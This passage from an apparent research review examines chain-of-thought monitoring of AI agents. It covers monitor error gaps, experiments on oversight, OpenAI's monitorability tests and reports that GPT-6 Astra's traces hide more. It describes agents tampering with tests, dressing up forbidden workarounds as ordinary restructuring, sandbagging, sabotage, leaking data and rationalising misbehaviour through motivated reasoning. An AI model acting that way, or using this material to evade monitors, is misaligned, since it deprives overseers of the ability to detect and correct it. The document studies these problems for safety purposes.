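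- It may have the wrong idea of how this agent's reasoning relates to its output. If it believes that the agent acts on such a thought only 30% of the time, it gives a score of 0.3. The paper calls this error the information gap.
- It may predict the output correctly but fail to draw the right judgement from it. If it expects the change with 90% probability but considers such a change legitimate two times out of three, its score is 0.9 × 1/3, which is also 0.3. This is the elicitation gap, which the paper mostly calls elicitation error.

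The scores are the same, so a developer can't tell from the score alone which error the monitor made. Anwar and colleagues measure both gaps with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly one set of probabilities approximates another. It is zero when the two are identical. They prove that together the gaps limit how far a real monitor's accuracy can fall below the ideal monitor's:

accuracy shortfall ≤ √(2 × (information gap + elicitation gap))

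If the two gaps add up to 0.02, the real monitor is at most 20 percentage points less accurate than the ideal one. If they add up to 0.005, the limit is 10 points. Above 0.5, the limit is at least 100 points, which rules nothing out. The formula gives only the worst case, and applying it to a deployed monitor would require probabilities that nobody knows exactly. Its main use is to show that a developer has to keep both gaps small.

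A developer can narrow the information gap by choosing a monitor that better predicts the agent's behaviour, or by training the monitor on examples of the agent's prompts, traces and outputs. To narrow the elicitation gap, the developer can use a more capable monitor, give it more computation for each verdict, or find a more reliable way to get the right judgement, such as clearer instructions.

The elicitation gap depends on the monitor and the judgement it has to make, which fits the absolute hypothesis. The information gap depends on the particular pair of models, but more on the monitor's familiarity with the agent than on their relative ability. A small monitor trained on an agent's transcripts could predict that agent better than a large one that has never seen them. The ratio of the two models' time horizons would not reflect this advantage.

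Anwar and colleagues expect the elicitation gap to be the larger one for current models, because they have little ability to reason in a code that others can't read. Showing the monitor the output as well as the trace should make the elicitation gap relatively larger still, because the monitor then only has to judge what the agent did, not predict what it will do. METR's monitors and GPT-4o made errors of judgment when they described a suspicious act correctly and then excused it.

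### Using the agent's own model as the monitor

A developer can eliminate the information gap by using the agent's own model as the monitor. The ideal monitor needs the probability that the agent will produce each output after a given trace, and the agent's model defines those probabilities. Anwar and colleagues use this to explain an earlier finding that a model trained to reason in a private code was its own best monitor.

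The elicitation gap remains when the monitor is a copy of the agent. If the agent's model rates changing an expected total as acceptable whenever a test looks wrong, a second copy may predict the change perfectly and approve it for the same reason. Baker and colleagues suggest that a copy might be able to read reasoning that has become unreadable to people and other models, but that developers would have to rule out collusion between the copies. A copy also costs more to run than a small monitor, and developers may trust it less than an older one.

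Nor can any monitor recover information that the trace doesn't contain. Anwar and colleagues express this using mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. They compare a monitor that reads the prompt and the trace with one that reads only the prompt, assuming that both are ideal:

gain in accuracy from the trace ≤ √(2 × mutual information between trace and misbehaviour, given the prompt)

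If the trace contains no information about the misbehaviour beyond what the prompt already shows, the gain is zero. This can happen even when the trace is closely related to other features of the output. For example, an agent might write at length about how it will name its variables without mentioning the tests, and that trace would not help a monitor detect tampering with them.

In one of the paper's experiments, the monitor and the agent both started as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. The agent then trained on hard mathematics problems with a faulty checker that accepted any negative number as correct. The monitor stayed the same and read only the prompt and the trace. Its accuracy fell sharply as the agent trained, even when the agent's reward depended only on the checker.

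The two models were equally capable at the start, so an initial capability gap can't explain the fall. By the end, the monitor was an outdated copy of the agent, which could have opened an information gap. But the researchers' estimate of the mutual information between trace and answer also fell. The trace therefore probably contained less information about the answer, and even an up-to-date copy of the agent might not have done much better.

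### What happens when a monitor knows what to check

If the elicitation gap is the main problem, better instructions might help as much as a better model. *The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) tested this with nine language models, from the small Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. Each model read a short exchange in which a customer of a shared service asked for personal information and an assistant supplied it. The model then decided whether the information belonged to that customer or had leaked from someone else's records. The test did not include an agent working on a long task or a reasoning trace.

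Xu controlled how much evidence the exchange contained. In the hardest version, the real and leaked values came from the same pool of four plausible values, and a coin toss decided which was real and which was leaked, so nothing in the exchange could show whether a delivery address belonged to the right person. In the easiest version, every leaked value was of the wrong type. For example, a customer asked for a delivery address and received the blood type "O+".

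The results are in balanced accuracy, the average of the catch rate and the share of innocent cases that the monitor leaves alone. Guessing scores 50%. The best possible score depends on the total variation distance, which measures how far the innocent and leaking exchanges differ. It is 0 if the two kinds look identical and 1 if they never overlap:

best possible balanced accuracy = 1/2 + 1/2 × total variation distance

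If half of the leaked values are of the wrong type, the distance is 0.5 and no monitor can average more than 75%. Xu defines the oversight gap as the difference between this limit and what a monitor achieves. This gap distinguishes cases where the evidence is missing from cases where the monitor fails to use it.

In the hardest version, all nine models scored about 50%, which was the best they could do. In the easiest, a 20-line program that checked the value against a list scored 100%, while the language models averaged 60.9% and the best of them reached 70%. Several of the more advanced models were among the worst because they gave nearly the same verdict every time.

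Xu found no link between a model's general capability and its shortfall. The Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings and runs from −1 to 1, was 0.15 (p = 0.71). If the two were unrelated, a correlation at least this far from zero would turn up about 71% of the time.

Nine models are too few to show that capability is irrelevant, however. The correlation would have to be at least about 0.7, positive or negative, to be significant at the usual 5% level. A standard approximation puts the 95% interval around Xu's estimate at roughly −0.6 to 0.7, so the true relationship could be strong in either direction. The models' scores also lay within about 20 points of one another, and most were poor, so there was little variation for capability to explain.

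The effect of instructions is more convincing. Xu added a rule telling the models to check whether the value was the right kind of thing for the field. Across the seven models that took both versions of the test, the average score on the easiest cases rose from 58.9% to 83.8%, closing 61% of the gap to 100%. On the hardest cases it stayed at about 50%, as expected when there is nothing to find. The models could make the comparison but mostly didn't until told to. Xu doesn't explain the remaining 16 points but says capability may account for some of them.

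On the hardest cases, models needed extra evidence as well as a rule. Xu gave them either the customer's true stored value or a second run of the same request with the other customers' data changed. If the answer changes between runs, it must have depended on someone else's data. The table shows average balanced accuracy with and without a rule telling the model to compare the two.

| Evidence | Without a comparison rule | With a comparison rule |
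|---|---|---|
| The exchange alone | 50.5% | 50.4% |
| A second run | 65.8% | 90.0% |
| The stored true value | 68.2% | 100% |

When the model saw only the exchange, the rule told it to imagine a second run and compare it with the first. This didn't help, because the imagined value matched the real one only 1.2% of the time. The six models that scored 100% needed both the true value and the instruction to compare. In another test, models that compared only the stated value across eight runs averaged 99.8%. The near-perfect scores therefore don't mean that a sentence of advice can fix any monitor.

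A model that makes one kind of comparison well may still fail at another. Xu repeated the experiment with sycophancy, in which a model's verdict follows the opinion of the person asking. With a second run and a rule, the models averaged 83.9%, but scores ranged from 50% to 100%. GPT-4o-mini, which had scored in the high nineties on leaks, scored 50%. The rule lowered GPT-4o's score from 99% to 89%. If monitors need a minimum competence, a developer has to test for it separately for each type of misbehaviour.

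Xu varied the monitor and never the agent, so the experiment can't test whether the gap between them decides the outcome. The results also depended heavily on how the test was worded and constructed. An earlier version contained a hidden pattern in the values, and correcting it overturned three findings. Xu then withdrew a fourth, that the shortfall was independent of capability, because of the effect of the added rule. The remaining results suggest that a monitor's general ability is a poor guide to how well it will use the evidence it is given.

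### Evidence for a minimum level

Some models are too weak for instructions to help. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) tested three sizes of the open model Qwen 3 as judges. Each had to pick the better of two answers to a question, and the researchers showed every pair in both orders so that favoring the first answer wouldn't help. The table gives each model's accuracy when it reasoned before deciding. Guessing would score 50%.

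| Judge | Ordinary chat | Difficult chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 83.0% | 46.6% | 48.1% | 70.3% |
| 1.7 billion parameters | 93.0% | 60.1% | 71.7% | 86.9% |
| 4 billion parameters | 96.1% | 78.8% | 87.7% | 96.1% |

The smallest model did no better than guessing on difficult chat and safety, though it judged ordinary chat well. Jayarao and colleagues conclude that a judge needs a minimum level of capability to be reliable. As in Xu's experiment, that level depends on what is being judged. Scores on difficult chat also rise steadily with model size, so reliability there seems to improve gradually rather than become assured above a threshold.

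Detailed written criteria for judging safety raised the two larger models' scores by 13 and 11 points when they answered without reasoning first, but lowered the smallest model's score by 4 points. Clearer instructions seem to help only models that can apply them. However, seven worked examples raised the smallest model's safety score from 48% to 58%.

These models compared chat answers, and none had to follow an agent through a long transcript. The study supports the idea that judging in general requires a minimum competence, but it doesn't show how large an agent monitor needs to be. A reader commenting on an Alignment Forum post by Arnav, Bernabeu-Pérez and colleagues suggested that whether a monitor passes an absolute capability threshold may matter more than how much less capable it is than the agent.

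### When the trace admits the influence and the monitor accepts it

The agent's stated intention made GPT-4o's task easy, but such statements don't guarantee detection. In *Investigating CoT Monitorability in Large Reasoning Models*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) gave six open reasoning models multiple-choice questions in mathematics, science and ethics, with a cue pointing to a wrong answer. The cue was either a supposed professor's opinion or a data field that listed the answer. A monitor then looked for signs that the agent had relied on the cue or misbehaved in some other way.

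In one example, the agent openly acknowledged in its trace that it had used the answer in the data field, and the monitor described this as a reasonable use of the information. The trace was faithful and the monitor could read it, so the miss was an error of judgement, which makes it an elicitation gap. A single example doesn't show how often such misses occur.

The study's overall figures don't supply that rate either. For each agent, Yang and colleagues calculated how much misbehaviour escaped by multiplying two averages:

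escape rate = share of runs in which the cue changed the answer × share of all runs that the monitor did not flag

Suppose the cue changes the answer in 20% of runs and the monitor flags 90% of all runs. The formula gives 2% regardless of which runs the monitor flags. The true figure could be anywhere from zero, if the monitor flags every run in which the cue changed the answer, to 10%, if it passes only such runs.

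The average escape rates were low, between 1.2% and 3.6%, but the monitor also flagged many runs in which the agent had resisted the cue. By a similar calculation, these false alarms made up between 31% and 59% of all runs. Among the candidate monitors compared, GPT-4o-mini raised the most false alarms and GPT-5-nano missed the most misbehaviour, so a single level of competence would not describe how they differ.

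In the main experiment, the monitor was always Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite while the agents varied in size, so the relative hypothesis would predict more escapes for larger agents. Among the three DeepSeek agents, the escape rate rose with size, from 1.2% to 2.8% and then 3.6%. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that more capable models escape monitoring more effectively. But among the three Qwen3 agents, the smallest had the highest rate, at 3.3%, compared with 2.3% and 2.5% for the two larger ones.

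## How reasoning length and monitor compute change detection

A developer can change what a monitor catches without replacing the monitor or the agent. The agent can reason for longer before it acts, which gives the monitor more to read, or the monitor can reason for longer before it gives a verdict. In December 2025, OpenAI measured both effects in the paper *Monitoring Monitorability*, using 13 evaluations in 24 test environments. It also trained models of different sizes to see whether larger ones are harder to monitor.

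### How the tests establish what the agent did

The suite contains intervention, process and outcome-property tests, and each kind has its own way of establishing the right verdict.

Intervention tests compare many runs with and without a change, such as a hint that favours answer B to a multiple-choice question. The monitor has to judge whether the hint influenced the agent, which might have picked B anyway. Suppose the agent picks B in 20% of runs without the hint and in 60% with it. The share of B answers in the hinted runs that the hint must have caused is then at least

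(60 − 20) / 60 = 2/3

Guan and colleagues use this ratio to score the monitor. Nobody knows which runs make up the two thirds, so a monitor that flags enough of the B answers gets full credit even if it flags the wrong ones.

For each problem, the researchers collect 30 runs with the change and 30 without. They keep the problem only if the effect, measured in 18 runs of each kind, is more than 1.96 times its standard error. In the example, the effect is about 2.7 standard errors, so they keep the problem. If the hint raised the share of B answers only from 20% to 40%, the effect would be about 1.3 standard errors and they would usually drop the problem. The scores therefore describe strong influences better than weak ones. They can also cover different problems for different agents, since a hint that sways one agent may not sway another.

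A process test uses a problem that can be solved in only a few ways, such as a mathematical problem that requires certain theorems. Human experts list the possible routes, and the monitor has to detect which steps the agent took. An agent that reaches the right answer must have followed a listed route, provided the experts missed none. A wrong answer is weak evidence of which route the agent took, so these tests measure how often the monitor finds the steps but not how often it raises a false alarm.

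An outcome-property test relies on something researchers can check in the output. In the suite's impossible coding tasks, for example, the agent's program must meet a limit on length or running time that is meant to rule out an honest solution. A run that passes all the tests counts as cheating.

That label is reliable only if no honest solution can meet the limit. If the researchers set the limit by shrinking a solution that a person wrote to be readable, a strong agent may find a program short enough to pass honestly. A monitor that doesn't flag the run would be right, but the suite would record a miss. If the limit is absurdly tight, an agent may assume it is a typo, change it and say so, and people can reasonably disagree about whether that is cheating. Honest solutions probably become more common as agents improve, so this kind of test could show a fall in monitorability that comes only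 from wrong labels.

### Longer traces are easier to monitor

OpenAI ran its agents at several levels of reasoning effort, which influences how long a model reasons before answering. Monitorability generally improved as the reasoning got longer. Most of the advanced reasoning models in the study, including three from other developers, were fairly easy to monitor. But monitorability was very low on Scruples, which tests whether the monitor can detect that the agent changed its answer to please the user.

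A longer reasoning trace gives an agent more chances to mention what influenced its answer. Suppose the prompt contains a hint that the answer is B. An agent that picks B after two sentences may never mention the hint. If it writes a page comparing the possible answers, it is more likely to say that the hint decided its choice. But a longer trace may still omit the hint, because the agent could fill the extra page with arithmetic that has no bearing on it.

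Varying the effort on the same problems helps separate the effect of reasoning length from that of difficulty, since harder problems also tend to produce longer traces. Xiong and colleagues found that two small reasoning models became less monitorable as logic puzzles grew larger, and were less monitorable on a difficult set of science questions than on an easier one. Comparing long traces from hard problems with short traces from easy ones could therefore make length appear to reduce monitorability when difficulty was the cause.

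### What training does to the trace

Reasoning models learn to use their reasoning traces through reinforcement learning, in which they attempt many tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earned a high reward. OpenAI had several reasons to fear that this training would make the traces less informative. Length limits reward the model for writing less. Even if nobody grades the trace, the model may learn to avoid lines of thought that tend to end in a low reward. Random drift could also change how it writes.

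In two of OpenAI's large training runs, monitorability rose during the early steps and then changed little. OpenAI warned that two runs are not many and that much larger ones might still reduce monitorability. On the sandbagging test, the apparent late fall was noise. From about step 600 onwards, Guan and colleagues had too few usable problems to report any score, so that test gives no evidence either way about the later steps.

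Xiong and colleagues saw a similar early rise when they trained models with 1.5 and 4 billion parameters. On average across the two models, training on mathematics raised g-mean², which combines catch rate and false alarm rate, by 0.11 within 300 steps. In the later phase, the score fell 0.04 below that peak. Training on a mixture of mathematics, code, science and instruction-following tasks raised it by 0.15 in the early phase and another 0.09 in the later one. The early gain is based on the best score in the first 300 steps, so a lucky result makes the early phase look better and the later one worse.

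Training an agent to write more may make it harder to monitor, even though raising a finished agent's effort helps the monitor. When Xiong and colleagues let the smaller model write up to 4,096 tokens (words or parts of words) per answer during training, its average score was 0.36. With a limit of 8,192 tokens, it was 0.29, although the model solved slightly more problems. They suggest that the looser limit encourages rambling, repetitive reasoning.

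They also tested whether more capable versions of a model are easier to monitor. The correlation between capability and ease of monitoring was weak, and its direction varied. For the smaller model, it was positive in mathematics but often negative elsewhere. For the larger model, it was negative in mathematics and positive in code. The training data mattered more. After a final stage of instruction-following tasks, the larger model's best score was 0.64, compared with 0.54 without such tasks, and the smaller model's was 0.57, up from 0.42.

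These are small models, and most of the tests measured whether a monitor could spot a hint's influence. Xiong and colleagues warn that a trace could mention the hint and score well on such tests without having led to the answer. Judging by the models' attention (how they weigh earlier text), the answer in the highest-scoring versions tended to draw more on the prompt and less on the trace.

### What a more monitorable agent costs

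A larger model does more computation for each token it writes, so it can do more of its reasoning without writing it down. A small model asked for 17 × 24 might write out 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68 before adding them, while a larger one might write 408 at once. If a larger model can also decide to cheat without writing out as much of its reasoning, a monitor has less to read. But a very small model may not use its written reasoning well enough to reveal much.

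OpenAI tested which effect is stronger by training a family of models whose initial training computation varied by a factor of about 100. It then gave them all reinforcement learning on the same mathematics, science and coding tasks and compared them at equal ability. In general, a developer that planned to run a large model at low effort could instead run a smaller one at higher effort and get a similarly capable agent that was easier to monitor, although the smaller model needed more computation in total.

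The numbers below are invented to illustrate the trade-off. Suppose the large model uses 10 units of computation per token and the small one uses 2.

| Agent | Tokens per task | Cost per task | Tasks solved | g-mean² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large model, low effort | 1,000 | 10,000 | 60% | 0.60 |
| Large model, more effort | 1,600 | 16,000 | 63% | 0.62 |
| Small model, high effort | 8,000 | 16,000 | 60% | 0.70 |

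Replacing the large model at low effort with the small model takes 60% more computation and leaves ability unchanged. A developer that is willing to use 16,000 units of computation loses three percentage points of ability by choosing the small model over the large one. OpenAI calls both the extra computation and the lost ability the monitorability tax.

At a 5% false alarm rate, a g-mean² of 0.60 corresponds to a catch rate of 63%, and 0.70 to a catch rate of 74%. If 100 of 10,000 runs involve misbehaviour, the small model lets the monitor catch 11 more of them, but the developer pays the extra cost on all 10,000 runs. The monitor also must read eight times as much of the agent's writing. Even if the small model writes five times as fast, each task takes 1.6 times as long. OpenAI left such delays out of its comparison.

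The trade may be worse on unfamiliar work. OpenAI measured ability on mathematics, science and coding problems much like those in training, and a small model that matches a larger one on those problems could do worse on others. OpenAI also trained each model only once, and it suggests that chance differences between training runs could explain why one medium-sized model was clearly off the trend.

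### When the monitor thinks for longer

OpenAI also tested many different monitors on the work of the same GPT-5 Thinking agent, running each monitor at several levels of effort. Larger and more capable monitors generally did better, and reasoning models did better when they reasoned for longer.

Both the relative and the absolute hypothesis predict that a better monitor catches more, so this result doesn't favour either. In practice, it means a developer who trusts only an older, weaker model can make it a better monitor by giving it more time to think, but more thinking can't supply facts missing from what the monitor reads.

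A second comparison is consistent with that limit. With o4-mini as the agent, OpenAI varied the monitor's effort under each of the three scopes. Extra thinking raised the monitor's scores more when it had access to the trace. If, for illustration, each doubling of the monitor's thinking added 0.03 to its score with the trace and 0.01 without it, eight times as much thinking would add 0.09 with the trace and 0.03 without it.

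A likely reason is that a trace contains clues that take some work to connect, such as a plan in one place and a different explanation later. With only a list of actions, the monitor may soon run out of evidence. OpenAI takes the result as a sign that monitoring the trace could scale better than monitoring actions alone. But it made this comparison with o4-mini, a fairly small reasoning model, and a stronger agent that writes less down might leave the monitor less evidence.

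Having a monitor reason at length about every run would take a lot of compute, so a developer might save it for runs that a quick first reading has flagged. In the earlier example, a monitor flagged 575 of 10,000 runs, 495 of them innocent. A slower second reading of those 575 could clear many of the false alarms with a small fraction of the compute needed to reason at length about all 10,000. It would not catch the 20 misbehaving runs that the first reading missed. To catch some of those, the developer would have to lower the threshold for flagging on the first reading and do more second readings.

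### Asking the agent afterwards

A developer can also get more text from the agent after it has finished. OpenAI kept the prompt, trace and answer in place and asked a follow-up question about the property being monitored, such as whether the agent had used the hint in a meaningful way or done "something sketchy". The agent then reasoned again before replying, and the monitor could read the new trace too.

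The questions generally improved monitorability, averaged over the test suite and four of OpenAI's reasoning models, from o3-mini to GPT-5 Thinking. They helped most when the agent had first worked at low effort, which is when its original trace was least informative. Asking repeatedly and showing the monitor all the new traces helped further. The improvement was smaller when the monitor saw only the agents' replies, because the replies revealed less than the reasoning.

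Follow-up questions use much less compute than a more monitorable agent, since the developer asks them only about the runs it wants to inspect. They come too late to stop an action the agent has already taken. If the developer asks only about flagged runs, the answers can confirm or clear an alarm but can't reveal a run the monitor missed, so the developer would also have to ask about some runs picked at random. OpenAI tried only a few wordings and calls the results preliminary.

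### Lower scores for GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, then its most capable broadly deployed model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is harder to monitor than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and that its trace is less likely to contain incriminating information. Monitors failed outright mostly in adversarial tests, in which researchers told the agent to avoid detection. In those tests, monitors missed deliberate underperformance and some sabotage.

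The decline also appeared in tests without any such instruction. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results from running the suite on both agents with GPT-5.6 Sol as the monitor.

| What the monitor saw | Astra's g-mean² compared with Sol's |
|---|---|
| Reasoning trace only | Lower at most trace lengths, with a smaller gap for long traces |
| Actions and answers only | Higher |
| Full transcript | Lower at most lengths |

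Most of the gap on traces arose because Astra wrote less. Its traces often left out or weakened evidence the monitor needed, and more of them were empty or nearly empty. At medium effort, Astra's traces were much shorter than Sol's, and it scored lower in almost every environment. Among longer traces of equal length, the gap largely closed in three environments. A developer who runs both agents at medium effort still faces the larger gap, because the effort setting doesn't fix trace length.

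In two environments, Astra stayed harder to monitor even when its traces were long. One involved destructive actions, and the other added a patient's opinion to a health question. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the reasons in its trace looked independent of it. For example, a patient's guess might move Astra towards a particular illness, while the trace contains only an argument from the symptoms. A monitor that reads only the trace would see a sensible medical argument and no sign that the guess mattered.

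Wording made a smaller difference on the impossible coding tasks. Astra often described a forbidden workaround as ordinary code restructuring, while Sol was more open about bypassing the limit. OpenAI says this is consistent with an increase in motivated reasoning, but doesn't treat it as proof that Astra was hiding anything.

The higher scores from actions and answers partly reflect a real improvement. On the patient-opinion questions and one other test, Astra's final answers more often cited the information that had influenced them, although its traces on the patient-opinion questions became less revealing. Elsewhere the improvement was an artifact of the test. In one environment where the agents had orders to leak confidential figures, Astra scored higher only because it was worse at hiding the leak.

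### How much of the decline comes from the monitor

GPT-5.6 Sol was both the monitor and one of the two agents in this comparison. It may have understood traces from another copy of itself better than traces from Astra, which would widen the gap between the two agents even if Astra's traces were just as informative. Anwar and colleagues describe this as an information gap. Familiarity can't explain the empty traces, because no monitor could detect anything from an empty trace alone. Both models come from OpenAI, so the results don't show how well another company's monitor would have done.

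The system card also gives cases in which the monitor or the labels were wrong. On the impossible coding tasks, Astra scored slightly higher than Sol for long traces because the monitor flagged as cheating some honest runs in which Sol had tried shortcuts and then removed them. In a test of whether the agent obtained consent before acting, most of the misses that researchers reviewed by hand were disagreements between the monitor and the grader that supplied the labels, such as over which file operation had needed approval.

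Some scores also rest on very few cases. When the monitor saw only actions and answers, Astra's lead over Sol on the consent test at medium effort came mostly from two runs that the monitor missed. The suite reports outcome-property results with as few as three positive cases, where the catch rate can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. OpenAI expects this problem to grow as agents behave better and leave fewer bad runs to detect.

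A weaker monitor also makes it harder to tell whether a new agent behaves better. In a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, OpenAI's monitor flagged 34 serious actions by Astra and 73 by Sol, which OpenAI takes as evidence that Astra is better aligned. If the two misbehaved equally often, the monitor must have caught Astra less than half as often as Sol. A gap that large seems unlikely for acts such as deleting a user's data, which are visible without the trace, but a smaller gap could account for part of the difference.

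### Reasoning that no longer needs writing down

Astra can also do much more than earlier models with its reasoning switched off, even on tasks that demand an immediate numerical answer. According to OpenAI, tests by the UK's AI Security Institute suggest that the time horizon without a reasoning trace may have grown about tenfold. If an agent can misbehave without writing out its reasoning, a monitor can judge only its actions. OpenAI had no plans to offer Astra with reasoning switched off, but the ability could still matter at ordinary settings, where Astra already leaves some traces empty.

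OpenAI also measures controllability, the share of reasoning traces in which a model obeys an instruction about the trace itself, such as to write only in lowercase letters. Longer traces are harder to control, so a fair comparison uses traces of similar length. For traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, the rate was 60.9% for Astra, 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking. A model that can shape its trace on request might also be able to shape it for other reasons, which makes the trace less trustworthy as evidence, though controllability doesn't measure how often models do this for other reasons.

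Astra's controllability rose especially during reinforcement learning, which had not happened with earlier models. OpenAI is fairly confident that it did not significantly reward or punish the content of the traces, and it is still looking for the cause of the rise. Although controllability differs from monitorability, the rise makes the two steady training runs of 2025 weaker evidence about newer models.

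The decline has limits. OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide the reasoning a task requires inside unrelated text, so the risk may be largely confined to misbehaviour that takes little reasoning. In one set of tests, a monitor that read the full transcript missed almost no sabotage, but it was tuned to catch as much as possible, with little weight given to false alarms. OpenAI's production system, which ranks alarms by urgency, sometimes failed to give sabotage the highest priority.

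*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki, November 2026) examines what drives these two abilities. Models whose initial training made them better at predicting text could do more without a trace, and some architecture changes had the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase controllability. Measuring these abilities is an imperfect substitute for measuring detection itself, but Pachocki concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their traces as they scale. In OpenAI's 2025 comparison of model sizes, larger models were also generally less monitorable at equal ability.

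A week later, OpenAI published a system card for the next version, GPT-6.2. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes the card's finding that trace monitoring is less effective against GPT-6.2 Astra than against GPT-6 Astra in some tests. thezvi expects trace monitoring to lose most of its value where it matters, though monitors that see both the trace and the actions can still catch particular attempts at sabotage. In September, OpenAI had said it would not accept a further decline in monitoring beyond a certain limit without new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations. The company is studying alternatives that read a model's internal activity instead of its written reasoning.

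## How training produces reasoning that justifies misbehaviour

When GPT-6 Astra described a forbidden workaround as ordinary restructuring, OpenAI said the wording was consistent with an increase in motivated reasoning. The term comes from psychology, where *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) uses it for people's tendency to reach the conclusions they want. *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990) argues that to believe what they want, people need a justification that would convince a neutral observer. They search their memory for facts and rules that support the conclusion they favour, and they don't notice that the search is one-sided. For example, a student who wants to do well may recall more past successes than failures and then feel that the evidence shows they will.

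The term "motivated reasoning" can apply to a language model even if the model has no wishes. Training can give it a strong tendency towards one kind of answer, which takes the place of a person's wish. The model's reasoning is motivated if it stresses the reasons for that answer and plays down the reasons against it.

### Motivated reasoning and unfaithful reasoning

A reasoning trace can be faithful or unfaithful to the process behind the answer, whether or not the reasoning is motivated.

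| | Not motivated | Motivated |
|---|---|---|
| **Faithful** | A model works through the premises of a logic puzzle, and its answer depends on those steps. | A model writes that it prefers an immediate reward and then discounts each principle against it. This lopsided weighing is what produces its answer. |
| **Unfaithful** | A model settles at once whether a sentence contains an anachronism, then lists correct facts as if they had led it to the answer. | A model switches to the answer given in a hint, then argues for that answer without mentioning the hint. |

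Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, found evidence of both kinds of unmotivated reasoning in five small models. They used a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations (the numbers it computes as it processes text). They tested whether the probe could predict the model's final yes or no from its activations just before it began to reason.

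For one of the models, Qwen 2.5 3B, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.996 on questions about anachronisms. The model's accuracy on these questions was 78.8% with or without reasoning, so it had apparently chosen its answer before writing the trace. On logic puzzles, the AUROC was only 0.690, and reasoning raised accuracy from 72.4% to 83.2%, so the written steps seem to have helped the model reach its answers.

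A model can settle on an answer before writing out its reasoning without the answer being biased. If a model immediately recognises that Napoleon couldn't have sent an email, the steps it then writes may misreport how it reached that answer, but the facts in them are correct and the model hasn't downplayed anything.

The opposite case is more troublesome for a monitor, because a faithful trace can still mislead. Suppose the agent repairing the invoice function has five facts available. Two suggest that the expected total of 10.05 is a typing error: the test is new, and another test in the file contains a wrong date. Three suggest that the total is right: a hand calculation gives 10.05, the customer's order shows 10.05, and the reported bug is that the function rounds down. If the agent considers the first two facts and only one of the other three, its trace can be a perfect record of its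 reasoning and still show two reasons for changing the test and one for leaving it alone. All five facts together give three reasons for leaving the test alone and two for changing it.

This trace accurately shows a monitor how the agent reached its decision, but it gives a biased selection of the evidence on whether the decision was right. Checking the trace for false statements wouldn't reveal this bias, because it contains none.

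### Rewarding one answer and then asking for the opposite

Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, produced motivated reasoning by training a model towards one kind of answer and then giving it written principles that called for the opposite. They used Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small open model from Meta, which had to write its reasoning and its answer in separate blocks.

The prompts came from three collections. One held 300 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test of whether models refuse such requests. Another held 288 choices between a certain outcome and a gamble, and the third held 299 choices between an immediate reward and a more valuable one later. For each set of choices, the researchers trained separately toward each of the two options, which made five settings.

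| What training rewarded | What the principles asked for at test time |
|---|---|
| Complying with harmful requests | Avoiding dangerous, illegal or unethical content |
| Recommending the safe option | Seeking the highest payoff and accepting risk |
| Recommending the risky option | Seeking certainty and avoiding losses |
| Recommending the immediate reward | Seeking the greatest long-term benefit |
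| Recommending the delayed reward | Seeking the quickest benefit |

In each round of training, the model wrote 16 responses to every prompt. For the choices, a response scored 1 if it recommended the option that the researchers wanted to reward and 0 otherwise. For the harmful requests, a second copy of Llama rated how fully the response complied, from 1 to 10. The researchers did not simply take the rating it gave. They used the probability *p* that it assigned to each possible rating *i* and calculated an average:

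score = sum of *i* × *p*(*i*), for *i* from 1 to 10

If the rater put 60% probability on a rating of 8 and 40% on a rating of 9, the score was 8.4. Two responses that would both have received an 8 in whole numbers could therefore get different scores. Badly formatted responses lost a tenth of the maximum score.

The researchers then took the best and worst of the 16 responses and used a method called Kahneman–Tversky Optimization to make responses like the best more probable and responses like the worst less probable. They repeated the whole process for ten rounds, with new responses each time, and the average score usually reached its maximum by the end.

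Using the two extremes gives training a clear signal while the model's answers are still mixed. If the model recommends the rewarded option half the time, the chance that all 16 responses agree is about 1 in 33,000, so almost every prompt has responses that recommend different options. Once the model recommends the rewarded option 99% of the time, all 16 responses agree on about 85% of prompts, and the researchers had to break those ties arbitrarily.

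After training, the model answered between 58 and 62 new prompts in each setting, and this time it was given the opposing principles. In one prompt, it had to choose between a finely made katana, available now, and a legendary sword of immense power that would take a year to arrive. The principles required it to recommend whatever offered the greatest long-term benefit. Training had rewarded immediate options, and the model chose the katana.

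The model considered the principles in its trace. One of them, headed "helpfulness", required only accurate, relevant and comprehensive information, but the model treated it as a reason to meet current needs. It then discounted the principle about long-term value, on the grounds that the sword might not live up to its promise and that "I may not even need it in a year". A trace like this can occasionally persuade a monitor.

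Two versions of the same model, which differed only in what training had rewarded, justified opposite choices when offered a gamble or a certain gain. The version that had learned to prefer safety was given a principle about maximising payoffs, and wrote that the certain gain was itself the highest potential reward. The version that had learned to prefer risk was given a principle about certainty, and wrote that the gamble was worth it in this case. This resembles Kunda's observation that people might be able to justify opposite conclusions on different occasions without realising it.

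### Why the model writes justifications that nobody rewarded

This training did not reward the trace for being persuasive. For the choices, a program checked only which option the response recommended. For the harmful requests, a model scored compliance rather than the quality of an argument. The training prompts for the choices also left out the opposing principles, so the model being trained could not practise arguing around them.

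A likely explanation is that the training examples were whole responses, so training strengthened whatever reasoning led to the rewarded answer, sound or not.

At test time, the model strongly tended towards one answer, but it was instructed to discuss principles that supported the other. Following the principles would have gone against its training, while skipping or openly rejecting them would have gone against its instructions. Arguing that the principles support the trained answer is consistent with both, and a language model's training data contains many such arguments written by people. Howe and Carroll did not test this mechanism directly.

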